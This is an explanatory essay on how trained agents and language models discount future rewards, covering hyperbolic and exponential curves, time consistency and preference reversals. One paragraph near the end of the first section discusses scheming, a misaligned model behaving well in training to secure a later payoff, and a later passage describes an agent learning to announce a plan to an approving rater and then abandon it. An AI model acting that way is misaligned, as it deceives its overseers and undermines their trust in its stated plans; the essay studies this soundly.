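# Which Discount Structures Learned Agents Acquire During Training

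## Discount functions, preference reversals and the three places a discount can sit

Discounting means giving a reward less weight the later it arrives. Economists use it to describe how people choose between money today and money next year, psychologists measure it in people and pigeons, and computer scientists build it into the algorithms that train artificial agents. A discount function D(t) is the present weight of a reward that arrives after a delay t. By convention D(0) = 1, so an immediate reward counts in full.

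Whoever trains an artificial agent usually picks a discount function and writes it into the training program, but the trained agent does not necessarily weigh the future that way. Some agents learn several discount functions side by side. Language models will choose between money now and money later although nobody gave them a discount function for money. What discounting do trained agents end up with, and do they keep to the plans they make? Evidence on either question is easy to misread because "the agent's discount factor" can refer to at least three things.

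Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. After each action, the environment gives the agent a number, the reward. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by the weight the discount function assigns to its delay. A value function gives the return the agent can expect on average from each situation if it follows a given policy. The goal of training is to find a policy with a high expected return. Because the return depends on the discount function, changing that function can change which policy is best, even if every reward stays the same.

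### One choice under three discount functions

Suppose an agent can have $50 on day t or $80 on day t + 4. Both payments are certain, and each dollar adds the same utility before discounting.

Exponential discounting sets D(t) = γ^t. The discount factor γ multiplies value once for each step of delay, so value shrinks by the same proportion at every step, and γ = 1 means no discounting. With γ = 0.85 per day, $80 in four days is worth 80 × 0.85^4 today, or about $41.80, so the agent takes the $50. If both payments are delayed by ten more days, the $50 is worth about $9.80 today and the $80 about $8.20. Their ratio is the same as before, so the agent still prefers the $50. An exponential discounter with γ above roughly 0.889 would wait for the $80 however far off both payments are, and one with γ below that never would. A common summary of γ is the effective horizon, roughly 1/(1−γ) steps,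 beyond which rewards hardly affect the agent. The horizon is about 7 days for γ = 0.85 per day and 100 steps for γ = 0.99.

Hyperbolic discounting sets D(t) = 1/(1 + kt), which falls steeply at first and more slowly later. A larger k means less patience. With k = 0.25 per day, $80 in four days is worth 80/2, or $40, so this agent also takes $50 today. If both payments are delayed by another ten days, the $50 is worth 50/3.5, or $14.29, and the $80 is worth 80/4.5, or $17.78, so the agent prefers the $80. This is a preference reversal, in which the agent prefers the larger, later reward when both are far off but switches to the smaller, sooner one as they get closer, here when the $50 is about 2.7 days away.

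The quasi-hyperbolic, or β-δ, function departs from exponential discounting only at the present moment. Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, adopted it from a 1968 model of altruism between generations by Phelps and Pollak. Its weights are 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on, so when β is below 1, every delayed reward is reduced once by the factor β, and the weights then shrink exponentially with delay. Laibson plotted the curve for β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99. If those are daily figures, the agent takes the $50 if it is available today but prefers the $80 if the $50 is at least a day away.

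| Days until the $50 | Exponential, γ = 0.85 ($50 / $80) | Hyperbolic, k = 0.25 ($50 / $80) | β-δ, 0.6 and 0.99 ($50 / $80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 / 41.8 | 50 / 40 | 50 / 46.1 |
| 2 | 36.1 / 30.2 | 33.3 / 32.0 | 29.4 / 45.2 |
| 3 | 30.7 / 25.6 | 28.6 / 29.1 | 29.1 / 44.7 |
| 10 | 9.8 / 8.2 | 14.3 / 17.8 | 27.1 / 41.7 |

A hyperbolic agent reverses its preference in only some choices. With k = 0.25 and a four-day gap, it needs double the money to wait if the sooner payment is immediate, but only slightly more if both payments are far off. If the sooner payment is $50, a later payment between $50 and $100 will therefore cause a reversal once both are far enough off, while $120 never will. This helps explain an odd result in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017), which tested a simulated planning agent with various discount functions in a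 small environment with a delayed reward. The agent was consistent at every exponential setting, as theory predicts, but also at every hyperbolic setting except κ = 1.8 (κ corresponds to k). At that setting, it planned at each step to start on the delayed reward at the next step, and never started. Tests at only the other hyperbolic settings would have missed this inconsistency.

### Why exponential discounting is special

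Strotz (1956) showed in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* that a person who discounts by delay and keeps reconsidering a plan will stick to it only if their discount function is exponential.

For the proof, suppose an agent's weights D(t) are all positive. Seen from today, one unit of reward at delay s + 1 is worth D(s+1)/D(s) units at delay s. After s days, the same two dates lie at delays 1 and 0, so the exchange rate between them is D(1)/D(0), which equals D(1) because D(0) = 1. If the two rates differ, some pair of rewards has a ratio between them, and the agent will prefer one of those rewards today and the other s days later, having learned nothing new. Ruling this out for every possible pair requires D(s+1)/D(s) to equal D(1) for every s. Writing γ for D(1), we get D(2) = γ², and in general D(t) = γ^t. Conversely, if D(t) = γ^t, the passage of n days multiplies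 the value of every future reward by the same number, 1/γ^n, so their order doesn't change.

In the running example, the four-day delay multiplies the hyperbolic agent's value for the later reward by 0.5 when the earlier reward is close, and by 0.78 when it is ten days away. The ratio of the two rewards, 50/80 = 0.625, falls between these factors, so the agent's preference switches from the larger reward to the smaller one as they get closer.

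Strotz's condition applies to discounting by delay, which he distinguished from discounting by date. The weight he put on drinking champagne next September 26 might depend on how far away that day was, or on its being his birthday. Only a weight that depends on the delay changes as the day approaches. An agent is time-consistent if its later self, having learned nothing new, still wants to carry out the earlier plan. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) let an agent use a new list of weights at every step, with one weight for each calendar date, and proved that it is time-consistent exactly when all the lists are proportional to one another over the dates that remain. Recent theory still uses weights fixed by date. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) extends its results on a very general learning agent to time-consistent sequences of such weights that decay faster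 than a geometric one.

A fixed end date does not cause preference reversals. An agent that cares equally about everything before day 12, and not at all about anything after it, prefers $50 on day 10 to $80 on day 14, and it still does when day 10 arrives.

An agent whose window moves along with it can reverse its preferences. Suppose the agent cares equally about everything less than five days away. On day 6 it takes only the $50 into account and plans to collect it. By day 10 the $80 has come inside the window, and the agent decides to wait. Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which switching to later rewards leaves the agent with nothing. Their agent can cash in once, for 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on, and its window covers the current step and the next. Since the next payment is always larger, the agent always waits and never collects. An exponential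 agent with γ = 0.85 values the first three options at 0.5, 0.567 and 0.542, and the rest at less, so it waits one step and takes the 2/3.

Game-playing programs that search to a fixed depth have moving windows, but Lattimore and Hutter remark that serious trouble seems rare there, presumably because few games give rewards in the pattern that would cause it. They also proved that an agent whose preferences are nearly consistent over time does nearly as well as a consistent one. Its loss, as judged by its initial preferences, cannot exceed a sum of the differences between the weights it uses at different times. Small numerical errors in a trained agent's exponential discount therefore cannot cause large losses.

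An exponential agent can still choose badly, even though its preferences are consistent. With γ = 0.85, the agent in the example turns down the $80 every time. Hutter's earlier *General Discounting versus Average Reward* describes the general problem that, however long the effective horizon is, some task needs a longer one.

### What a model with frozen weights can and cannot do

*Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015) separates three properties that people loosely call consistent preferences. Preferences are stationary if, on any one day, the choice between two payments depends only on the amounts and the time between them, so delaying both payments by ten days does not change the choice. They are time-invariant if the choice between the same amounts at the same delays does not depend on the date it is made, so an agent that takes $50 now over $80 in four days would do so again next month. They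 are time-consistent, as before, if the ranking of two payments on fixed dates does not change as the dates approach.

Any two of time invariance, stationarity and time consistency imply the third. Suppose that on day 0 an agent prefers $80 on day 14 to $50 on day 10. If its preferences are time-invariant, then on day 10 it prefers $80 on day 24 to $50 on day 20, because the delays are the same. If its preferences are also stationary, moving both payments ten days earlier doesn't change the ranking, so on day 10 it prefers $80 on day 14 to $50 that day. This matches its ranking on day 0, so the agent is time-consistent. The other two cases work the same way.

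Each property can also hold alone. A hyperbolic agent has only time invariance. The agent with a fixed end date has only time consistency, which fits Millner's (2018) remark that time consistency does not require time invariance. An agent that discounts exponentially every day, but with γ = 0.95 on Monday and γ = 0.85 on Thursday, has only stationarity. On Monday it plans to wait for the $80, but by Thursday it wants the $50. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that stationarity has any appeal of its own, since someone may want wine on day 10 in particular without ever disagreeing with a future self about it.

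People's time preferences vary a good deal. Halevy asked first-year economics students to choose between $100 and an amount from $99 to $110 a week later, with the $100 available either immediately or in four weeks. Four weeks later, he repeated the immediate choice. Of the 117 students he analysed in the main experiment, 48% were time-consistent, or 60% allowing for an error of one line on the list of choices. Among the 61 who were inconsistent, 25 had stationary preferences, so a questionnaire on a single day would have missed their inconsistency. Only 12 were time-invariant but not stationary, and only 3 of those 12 were present-biased, as a hyperbolic agent is.

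A language model with frozen weights is an easier subject, because the numbers that training adjusted no longer change. If a researcher asks it in January and again in June whether it would take $50 now or $80 in four days, and the prompt contains no date or record of earlier conversations, the computation is the same both times. Its answers may vary randomly, but the probability of each answer stays the same. The model is therefore time-invariant by construction and, by Halevy's result, time-consistent if and only if it is stationary. A researcher can present the near and distant versions of the choice in one afternoon and infer whether the model would later reverse its preference, an inference that would often have failed for Halevy's students.

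The argument assumes that the model answers every question afresh. A date in the prompt, a saved memory or an update that replaces the model with a new version can break time invariance. An agent in the middle of a long task often has the text of its earlier plan in its context, so its situation on day 10 differs from the day-0 question in more than the length of the delays. The argument also assumes that the answers express a preference. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) checked 30 models by swapping the order and the labels of the options, reasonably treating a choice that flips under such a swap as a response to surface form. Changing how the scenario was framed moved some models by more than 20 percentage points and left others almost unchanged.

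### Resolute, naive and sophisticated agents

The hyperbolic agent in the earlier example will choose on day 10 between $50 immediately and $80 on day 14. On day 0 it prefers the $80, but the discount function does not determine which it will end up with. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) distinguishes three ways to act on preferences that change over time.

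A resolute agent keeps the preferences it had at the start and collects the $80. A naive agent works out the best plan anew each time it acts, assuming it will follow through. Until some time on day 7 it intends to wait for the $80, then it changes its mind and takes the $50. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will choose on day 10 and plans around that. With no way to commit, this foresight doesn't help, and it also ends up with $50. But if someone offered on day 0 to lock in the $80 for a fee, the sophisticated agent would pay up to about $3.50 immediately, because on day 0 it values the $80 at $17.80 and the $50 at $14.30. The naive agent sees no reason to pay, since it expects to wait anyway. Strotz had already described most of this. He called the naive person a spendthrift, and he discussed both precommitment and the strategy of choosing only among plans that one will actually follow.

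A naive agent can do worse than one that never starts. In an example from Skalse and Abate, buying a gym membership gives a reward of −1, exercising one step later gives −16, and the benefit one step after that is 30. With D(t) = 1/(1 + t), the full plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the outset. Once the agent has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1 and going home is worth 0. The resolute agent buys the membership and exercises. The naive agent buys it and goes home, ending with −1. The sophisticated agent predicts that it would go home, so it never buys the membership and ends with 0.

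Sophistication also has drawbacks. Rabin and O'Donoghue (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, found that it reduces procrastination over unpleasant tasks but makes people seize immediate rewards even earlier. There may also be several sophisticated policies, and foresight alone gives no reason to prefer one. For the agent with the two-step window, Lattimore and Hutter found exactly two. One would collect its reward at odd steps and the other at even steps, for rewards of 1/2 and 2/3 respectively.

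A resolute agent may need to keep track of time. Skalse and Abate prove that an agent can reach the same situation at different times, and that the action its original plan calls for may depend on when it arrives. A policy that considers only the current situation therefore cannot always be resolute, but one with access to its history can. Under exponential discounting, the three kinds of agent coincide and are all optimal. An agent that never reverses might therefore be exponential, or it might be hyperbolic and resolute.

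### Three places a discount can sit

The training discount is the discount factor inside the learning algorithm. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, point out that reinforcement learning researchers usually treat it as part of the problem's definition but have also come to tune it like any other setting, partly because its size affects how stable learning is. Its value may therefore carry very little information about how patient anyone wanted the agent to be.

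A trained agent can also look impatient for reasons unrelated to its training discount. Suppose the training discount γ is 1, so the algorithm does not discount, but the environment has a 15% chance of ending the run each day. An agent that waits four days for the $80 collects it only about 52% of the time, so the best policy is to take the $50, as it would be if γ were 0.85. The 15% is a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time of losing the agent or the reward before collection. A known, constant hazard rate produces exponential discounting, while uncertainty about the rate can produce a hyperbolic curve.

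The discount in a learned value estimate is a separate matter, because an agent can hold many such estimates at once. Fedus and colleagues trained networks to estimate value under many discount factors together, and combined the estimates so that the agent acted on an approximately hyperbolic discount. An agent might have two estimates, one at γ = 0.85 and one at γ = 0.95. Waiting for the $80 is worth 41.8 under the first estimate, which favors taking the $50, and 65.2 under the second, which favors waiting. We can't say what this agent's discount factor is until we know which estimate governs its actions, or how the agent combines them.

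A discount can also appear in the trained agent's choices. For a language model answering questions about money, this may be the only one of the three that is observable. *EconEvals* (2025) offers models $100 now or a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years, and computes the annual interest rate that best fits their answers, provided the answers are consistent enough to have one. In further trials, the prompt states an interest rate for the model to apply, which helps to distinguish impatience from bad arithmetic. However, the prompt asks the model to choose on behalf of a user, so the fitted rate could reflect the model's idea of good advice as much as any preference of its own. The fitted rate is also in different units from a training discount. It applies to described time, meaning delay in the world that the prompt describes, whereas a training discount may count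 token time, meaning delay in the model's own output steps.

It is hard to infer a discount function from choices, because the agent that takes $50 now may be impatient or may just have little use for the other $30. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2020) shows that, in its β-δ model, any values of β and δ can reproduce the observed choices exactly when paired with a suitable set of utilities. Extra assumptions about the utilities usually make β and δ recoverable in principle, but in practice the data determine the product βδ fairly well and the separate factors poorly.

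Even a clear reversal does not prove that the discount curve is hyperbolic. Strotz's argument assumes one discount function for all rewards, but people often discount small sums faster than large ones. Suppose an agent discounts the $50 at γ = 0.80 per day and the $80 at γ = 0.88. It chooses $50 today over $80 in four days (50 against 48.0), but prefers the $80 when both are ten days further off (5.4 against 13.4), even though both of its curves are exponential. *In Search of the Preference Reversal Zone* tested this possibility on 107 people. The experimenters estimated each person's discount rates for a small and a large sum, then used them to predict which pairs of choices would produce a reversal. Neither hyperbolic nor exponential curves predicted reversals well. Hyperbolic curves predicted them somewhat better, while exponential curves generally fitted the choices better, so a good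 fit is weak evidence about what an agent will do next.

The distinctions matter for misaligned models, whose goals differ from those their developers intended, because such a model might behave well during training to get a much later payoff. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) ties this kind of scheming to goals that extend beyond the training episode. It also notes that developers may use short episodes to train for long-term goals, since running many year-long episodes of, say, profit-making would take too long. Whether the model would wait for the payoff therefore depends on the discounting in its choices rather than on the γ in its training code. Whether it would stick to the plan depends on its being time-consistent or resolute, which training may itself encourage.

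## Theory: how uncertainty and averaging produce hyperbolic curves

A hyperbolic curve can appear even when no agent has hyperbolic preferences, because an average of different exponential curves falls steeply at first and more slowly later. The curves may come from the different hazard rates one agent thinks possible, or from several agents who discount at different rates. Whether choices also reverse depends on how the average changes as time passes.

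### An unknown hazard rate

Suppose an agent doesn't mind waiting for a reward, except that it might die before collecting it. If the hazard rate is a known constant λ, the chance s(t) of surviving to time t shrinks at the rate λs(t), so s(t) = e^(−λt). A risk-neutral agent values a reward at its size times the chance of collecting it, so the survival curve is also its discount function, with γ = e^(−λ). Fedus and colleagues show that every policy has the same value whether the agent discounts by γ in a safe environment or doesn't discount but has a chance 1 − γ of dying at each step.

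The evolutionary theorist Peter Sozou asked in 1998 what happens if the agent does not know λ. Let its belief about λ be an exponential distribution with mean k, so that p(λ) = (1/k)e^(−λ/k), and low rates are more likely than high ones. Its chance of surviving to time t is then the average of e^(−λt) over that belief:

s(t) = ∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) ∫ e^(−λ(1/k + t)) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt),

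where the integrals run from zero to infinity. This is the hyperbolic function, and k now has a meaning, the agent's average estimate of the danger. The curve flattens because the dangerous possibilities do most of their damage early. Rewards a long way off are worth something only if the hazard rate is low, and in that case a few more days of waiting cost little.

Other beliefs about the hazard rate give other curves. For example, if every rate between 0 and k is equally likely, the same calculation gives (1 − e^(−kt))/(kt). The table compares three agents that all put the average hazard rate at 0.25 per day.

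| Delay in days | Rate known to be 0.25 | Uniform belief, 0 to 0.5 | Exponential belief, mean 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.779 | 0.787 | 0.800 |
| 4 | 0.368 | 0.432 | 0.500 |
| 14 | 0.030 | 0.143 | 0.222 |
| 40 | 0.00005 | 0.050 | 0.091 |

At long delays, both uncertain agents' curves fall roughly as 1/t, at a height that depends on how much probability the agent assigns to hazard rates near zero. The agent with the exponential belief has twice the density near zero, so its curve is nearly twice as high at 40 days. An agent certain that the rate is at least 0.1 has no such tail, because its curve cannot exceed e^(−0.1t).

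Takahashi, Ikeda and Hasegawa (2007), in *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards*, tested whether people hold beliefs of this kind. They had 31 students choose between hypothetical sums now and 1,000 yen after delays of one week to 25 years, then asked how sure the students were of getting the delayed money. Confidence fell hyperbolically with delay, as it must if Sozou's account is right, and the rate of decline was related to how steeply the students discounted. But a measure of how heavily each student marked down the delayed money for its perceived uncertainty did not correlate significantly with their discounting. The sample is small, so perceived risk may still explain some of the discounting, but probably not all of it.

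### Surviving is evidence

Sozou's averaged curve can be rational, but it does not follow that the agent will later change its mind, because an agent that is still alive when the rewards come close has learned something about the hazard rate. Accounts of Sozou's result often stop at the curve and leave out this learning. For example, *Hyperbolic discounting* (2018), an explanation for general readers, starts from a preference reversal, goes through the derivation above and concludes that hyperbolic discounting can be rational.

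Bayes' rule shows how much. At hazard rate λ, the chance of surviving s days is e^(−λs). Multiplying the original belief by this gives a new belief proportional to e^(−λ(1/k + s)). That is again an exponential distribution, now with mean k/(1 + ks). The survivor still has a hyperbolic curve, but a shallower one. Its weight for a reward τ days ahead is

1/(1 + kτ/(1 + ks)) = (1 + ks)/(1 + k(s + τ)) = D(s + τ)/D(s).

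Each remaining date's weight is its original weight multiplied by the same factor, 1 + ks, so no ranking of dated rewards can change.

In the earlier choice between $50 on day 10 and $80 on day 14, with k = 0.25, the agent at first prefers the $80. If it survives to day 10, its estimate of the hazard rate falls from 0.25 to about 0.071, and it values the $80 at $62.22, compared with $50 in hand. Both values have grown by a factor of 3.5 since day 0, so it still prefers the $80 and waits. The hyperbolic agent that took the $50 on day 10 reversed its preference only because it went back to k = 0.25, discarding ten days of evidence.

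This is a case of the age-dependent discounting that Lattimore and Hutter allow. For the updating agent, the delay that halves a reward's value is 1/k + s days, which is 4 days at the start and 14 days after ten days of survival. An agent that fixes any list of weights, hyperbolic or otherwise, to calendar dates and keeps using the remaining weights satisfies Lattimore and Hutter's proportionality condition, so it is time-consistent. If the list is hyperbolic, the agent also becomes more patient with age, as Lattimore and Hutter remark that people do. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* recommends a function of this type because it combines consistency with a growing effective horizon.

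The argument does not depend on the exponential belief. *Diminishing Impatience* (Halevy, 2005) proves that a Bayesian agent with an uncertain lifetime is time-consistent exactly when its pure time preference, the part of its discounting unrelated to risk, is exponential. The risk itself can follow any pattern, because conditioning on survival divides all later survival chances by the same number. Even a hazard that rises with age can produce a flattening curve. If the agent is unsure how frail it is, each year it survives suggests that it is less frail than it thought, and Halevy gives a condition under which this learning outweighs the effect of ageing.

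In one of Halevy's examples, people keep some promises and break others. Suppose 40% of promises are empty. The agent then discounts every delayed reward by 40%, however long the delay, in addition to ordinary exponential discounting. This gives the β-δ curve with β = 0.6. If δ = 0.99 per day, the agent again takes $50 today over a promised $80 in four days. Now suppose one person promises the agent a choice between $50 on day 10 and $80 on day 14. If the $50 is there on day 10, the agent knows that this person keeps promises, so it values the $80 at about $77 and waits. This agent would appear present-biased on a questionnaire given on a single day, even though it would never go back on a plan.

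A language model with frozen weights, queried in a new context each time, cannot learn from the passage of time in this way. If its curve is hyperbolic, it will reverse some choices, even if the curve originally reflected reasonable doubt about whether promises would be kept. A neural network that builds a hyperbolic value out of exponential ones and applies it unchanged at every step has the same problem. For the language model, the prompt can supply the missing evidence, for instance by mentioning that the payer has met every earlier deadline. A model that discounts because of risk should then become more patient, while one that simply prefers early rewards has no reason to.

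### Rewards that may arrive early

Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, saw that Sozou's model fails to explain reversals. They also argue that it predicts the opposite, since an agent that survives thinks the danger is smaller than before and should be even more determined to wait. By Halevy's calculation, this second claim is too strong. In the example above, the $80 is worth 1.24 times as much as the $50 on day 0 and on every later day until the $50 falls due, because the day-0 comparison already took into account that the choice matters only if the agent lives to day 10.

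Their own explanation makes the timing of the reward uncertain. A blackbird can watch a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush, though not both. The blackberries are worth more but will probably ripen later. Crows may strip the fruit at a known, constant hazard rate r, and the berries may also ripen early, with the same small probability density q at every moment before the expected date T. A crop of value V is then worth

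V × [ ∫ q e^(−rt) dt + (1 − qT) e^(−rT) ],

with the integral running from 0 to T. The first term covers early ripening and the second covers ripening on time.

This formula gives values for the dollar example when the $50 is most likely to arrive on day 10, the $80 is most likely to arrive on day 14, r = 0.15 and q = 0.02 per day. On day 0 the $50 is worth $14.10 and the $80 is worth $16.40, so the agent waits for the $80. If neither has arrived by day 6, they are worth $28.40 and $28.20, and the agent switches to the $50. On day 10 they are worth $50 and $45.50. Without any chance of early payment, the agent would prefer the $50 throughout.

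The switch happens because each day without payment uses up some of the chance of being paid early, and losing that chance lowers a prospect's value more when its reward is larger. The approaching due date raises the value of both prospects, but it raises them equally when they are worth the same. From then on, the larger reward is therefore worth less than the smaller one. Dasgupta and Maskin prove that the agent can switch only once, and always from the larger reward to the smaller.

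The result requires that the agent be indifferent between the two rewards at some moment before the smaller one is due. If their chances of early arrival differ, the smaller reward must be at least as likely as the larger to arrive at any given moment, but not so much more likely that its expected loss from another day's wait exceeds the larger reward's. The argument would fail if only the smaller reward could come early, because each day without its arrival would count against it.

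Dasgupta and Maskin stress that this agent is not inconsistent. It has learned that the money did not come early, and on day 0 it would already endorse waiting for the $80 at first and switching later. It would pay nothing to commit itself in advance. Inconsistency appears when an agent applies a habit suited to uncertain timing in a situation where the timing is fixed. They use this to explain experiments in which pigeons chose between a small, early portion of food and a larger, later one, and could peck a third key that removed the chance to switch. Few birds used that key at first. Of those that kept switching to the small portion, many eventually learned to peck the key and then waited for the large one. On this account, evolution had given the birds an urge to switch that helps where food sometimes comes early, and repetition taught them to block that urge in a laboratory where food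 never came early. An artificial agent could learn a similar habit from training tasks in which rewards sometimes come early, and then look inconsistent in a test with fixed delays.

### Averages over choosers

The same arithmetic applies when we average over people instead of hazard rates. Suppose one exponential chooser has a yearly discount factor of 0.9 and another has 0.5. The last column gives the factor by which their average weight shrinks each year.

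| Year | Patient chooser | Impatient chooser | Average weight | Yearly factor of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 0.250 | 0.530 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.125 | 0.427 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.590 | 0.031 | 0.311 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.001 | 0.175 | 0.90 |

By the end of year nine, the impatient chooser contributes only about half a percent of the average weight, so the average practically follows the patient chooser from then on.

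In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2011) give the example of a couple who maximize the sum of their utilities and have daily discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8. The couple prefers ten units of utility each today to fifteen each tomorrow, because the discounted totals are 20 and 19.5. If both options are delayed by a day, the totals become 13 and 13.35, so the couple prefers the fifteen. Neither partner's preference would reverse this way alone. Jackson and Yariv prove that any weighted sum of members' discounted utilities is present-biased if everyone has the same utility function and at least two members with nonzero weight have different discount factors. If the discount factors in a large group are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the group's discount curve is exactly 1/(1 + t). This is Sozou's integral again, since an even spread of γ is equivalent to an exponential distribution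 of λ with mean 1.

The best-known real case is a survey in *Gamma Discounting* (Weitzman, 2001), which asked economists what interest rate to use for weighing the costs and benefits of climate projects. The 2,160 who replied each gave a single constant rate, and the answers ran from −3% to 27%. Weitzman averaged the discount weights these rates imply. *Positively gamma discounting* (Freeman and Groom, 2014) recalculates the resulting collective rate as 4.00% a year over a one-year horizon, 2.41% over a century and 1.27% over 400 years.

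Freeman and Groom also ask whether the economists disagreed about ethics or about forecasts. If they held different ethical views, a larger survey would only describe the disagreement better, and the discount rate can still decline over time. If they were all forecasting the same future interest rate, each reply is evidence about that rate, and enough independent replies would remove nearly all the uncertainty. Even if the survey held no more information than 12 independent forecasts, the 400-year rate would be 72% of the short-term rate, compared with 32% on Weitzman's method. The estimated social cost of carbon is three times as high under one reading as under the other. Gollier (2016), in *Gamma discounters are short-termist*, objects to the method itself, arguing that no standard discounted social preference supports it in general.

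A group can avoid reversals by tying its averaged discount weights to calendar dates, as the updating agent does. With choosers whose factors are 0.9 and 0.5, the impatient member's say in the remaining decisions then shrinks every year, falling to half a percent after nine years. The updating agent shifts its weights by the same formula, but it is justified in doing so because survival is evidence against high hazard rates. Nine years of joint decisions give no evidence against impatience, so the impatient member could fairly complain about losing influence.

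Jackson and Yariv conclude that a group whose members discount differently must be time-inconsistent unless it ignores unanimous preferences or lets one member dictate. Millner and Heal, in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, reply that this conflates time consistency with stationarity. Such a group cannot have stationary preferences, but it can be time-consistent if it gives up time invariance, as it does when it fixes the weights to calendar dates. Time consistency was rare in Jackson and Yariv's laboratory experiments, where one subject chose on behalf of several with different discount factors. Three quarters of the choosers were present-biased, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent.

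### A model trained on many writers

Jackson and Yariv warn that an economist who fits one discount function to a mixed population may find present bias that no member has. Fitting a curve to a language model's answers carries the same risk, because the model learned from text by many people, and their average could be hyperbolic even if none of them discounts hyperbolically.

How much of this applies to a model depends on what it averages. Suppose it learned from only two writers, with yearly discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5. The first would value $100 in ten years at about $35 today, and the second at about 10 cents. The mean is about $17.50, and the means for different delays form the flattening curve in the table. If the writers instead chose between $50 in some year and $80 a year later, the patient one would always take the $80 and the impatient one the $50, however far off the dates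 were. A model that reproduced their choices in equal proportion would pick the $80 half the time at every distance and show no reversal.

Mixing writers who each discount exponentially can therefore produce average stated amounts that don't follow an exponential curve, but it cannot make the share of patient choices rise when both payments move further into the future. If that share does rise, either some writers reverse their own preferences, or the model blends values internally before it chooses, or its answers get noisier at long delays. The median discount curve of a group of people who discount exponentially is also exponential. The curve measured in a language model may therefore depend on whether the experimenter averaged its stated amounts or found the point where it picks each option half the time, which is a median.

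The mixture also shifts with the prompt. If the author of a passage has just turned down quick money, the passage probably comes from one of the patient writers, and a model that predicts text well should continue it with patient choices. The model's apparent discount rate can therefore change between prompts even if every writer's rate was constant.

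## Theory: does optimisation favour time-consistent agents?

Whether a trained agent with a hyperbolic discount curve will keep to its plans also depends on the date from which its training program measures delays. Two agents with the same curve can do opposite things if their programs measure from different dates.

### Two learners with one curve

In this example, a training episode is a single run that starts on day 0 and ends after day 14. The agent has nothing to decide until day 10, when it either takes $50 or waits until day 14 for $80. Both learners discount by D(t) = 1/(1 + 0.25t).

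The episode-scored learner has one adjustable number, the probability p of waiting when the choice comes up. After each episode, the training program adds up the rewards, weighting each by its delay from day 0. The $50 scores 14.29 and the $80 scores 17.78, so the expected score is 14.29 + 3.49p. Training increases p to raise this score, and after enough episodes the learner almost always waits.

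In each situation, the replanner calculates each option's hyperbolic value from that moment and picks the highest, without scoring the episode as a whole. On day 10 the $50 is worth 50 and the $80 is worth 40, so it takes the $50. More training doesn't change this choice, because it only makes the estimates of those values more accurate.

The episode-scored learner never compares 50 with 40, because it always discounts rewards from day 0. It therefore ends up resolute, although it may have no concept of a plan or of keeping one. The replanner is naive because at every step it discounts from the current day instead.

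The result changes if the policy cannot tell how much time has passed. Suppose the choice comes up on day 0 in some episodes and on day 10 in others, and looks the same both times. Judged from day 0, waiting loses 10 points if the choice comes on day 0 and gains 3.49 if it comes on day 10. A policy that knows the day can take the $50 on day 0 and wait on day 10, but one that doesn't must treat both alike. If more than about 26% of episodes offer the choice on day 0, that policy scores best by always taking the $50. On day 10 it then behaves exactly like the replanner, even though its rewards are always discounted from day 0. This is a case of Skalse and Abate's result that a resolute policy may need to know the time.

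Ko and Huh (2026), in *Beyond the Bellman Recursion*, count delays both ways in one method. They first train a network, which receives the time as an input, to increase the discounted return, counting delays from the start of each simulated run. They then choose each action with a new calculation that counts delays from the moment of decision. When the discount function is time-inconsistent, they aim for an equilibrium, the continuous-time counterpart of a sophisticated policy. Whether the finished agent follows its day-0 plan therefore depends partly on which stage's output the designer uses.

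### A fixed score and the Bellman equation

The episode-scored learner is time-consistent whenever its score is a weighted sum of rewards with one weight for each date, whether or not the weights are hyperbolic. The training program sets these weights, and an agent that keeps to them is time-consistent by Lattimore and Hutter's condition. The best action on day 10 is therefore the one the best day-0 plan assigned to that day. The same holds for exponential weights, for no discounting, and for a single grade at the end of the episode.

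This is the best argument that optimization favors consistency, but it holds only if the score stays fixed. Suppose a person with the hyperbolic function above rates each of the agent's decisions as it comes up. On day 0 the rater approves of a plan to wait for the $80, but on day 10 they approve of taking the $50. An agent that maximizes approval will learn to announce the patient plan and then abandon it. Optimization produces this reversal because the rater measures delays from the day of each rating.

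Many algorithms learn values without waiting for a whole episode's score. They rely on the Bellman equation, which says that the value of a situation is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next situation. If each action has a certain result, this is

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γV(s′) ],

where s′ is the situation that follows from taking action a in s. Ko and Huh set out what the equation requires. Let D(s, t) be the weight that the agent gives at time s to a reward at time t. The recursion works only if D(s, t) = D(s, u) × D(u, t) for every time u in between, a property they call multiplicativity.

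Hyperbolic discounting by delay lacks this property. The weight from day 0 to day 14 is 0.222, but discounting from day 14 to day 10 and then from day 10 to day 0 gives 0.5 × 0.286, or 0.143. An algorithm that stored the day-10 value of the $80 and discounted it back to day 0 would get $11.40 instead of the $17.80 given by the hyperbolic curve. Replacing γ with the hyperbolic weight for one day, 0.8, does not fix this. Applying that weight at every step produces an ordinary exponential agent with γ = 0.8, which takes the $50 however far away the rewards are.

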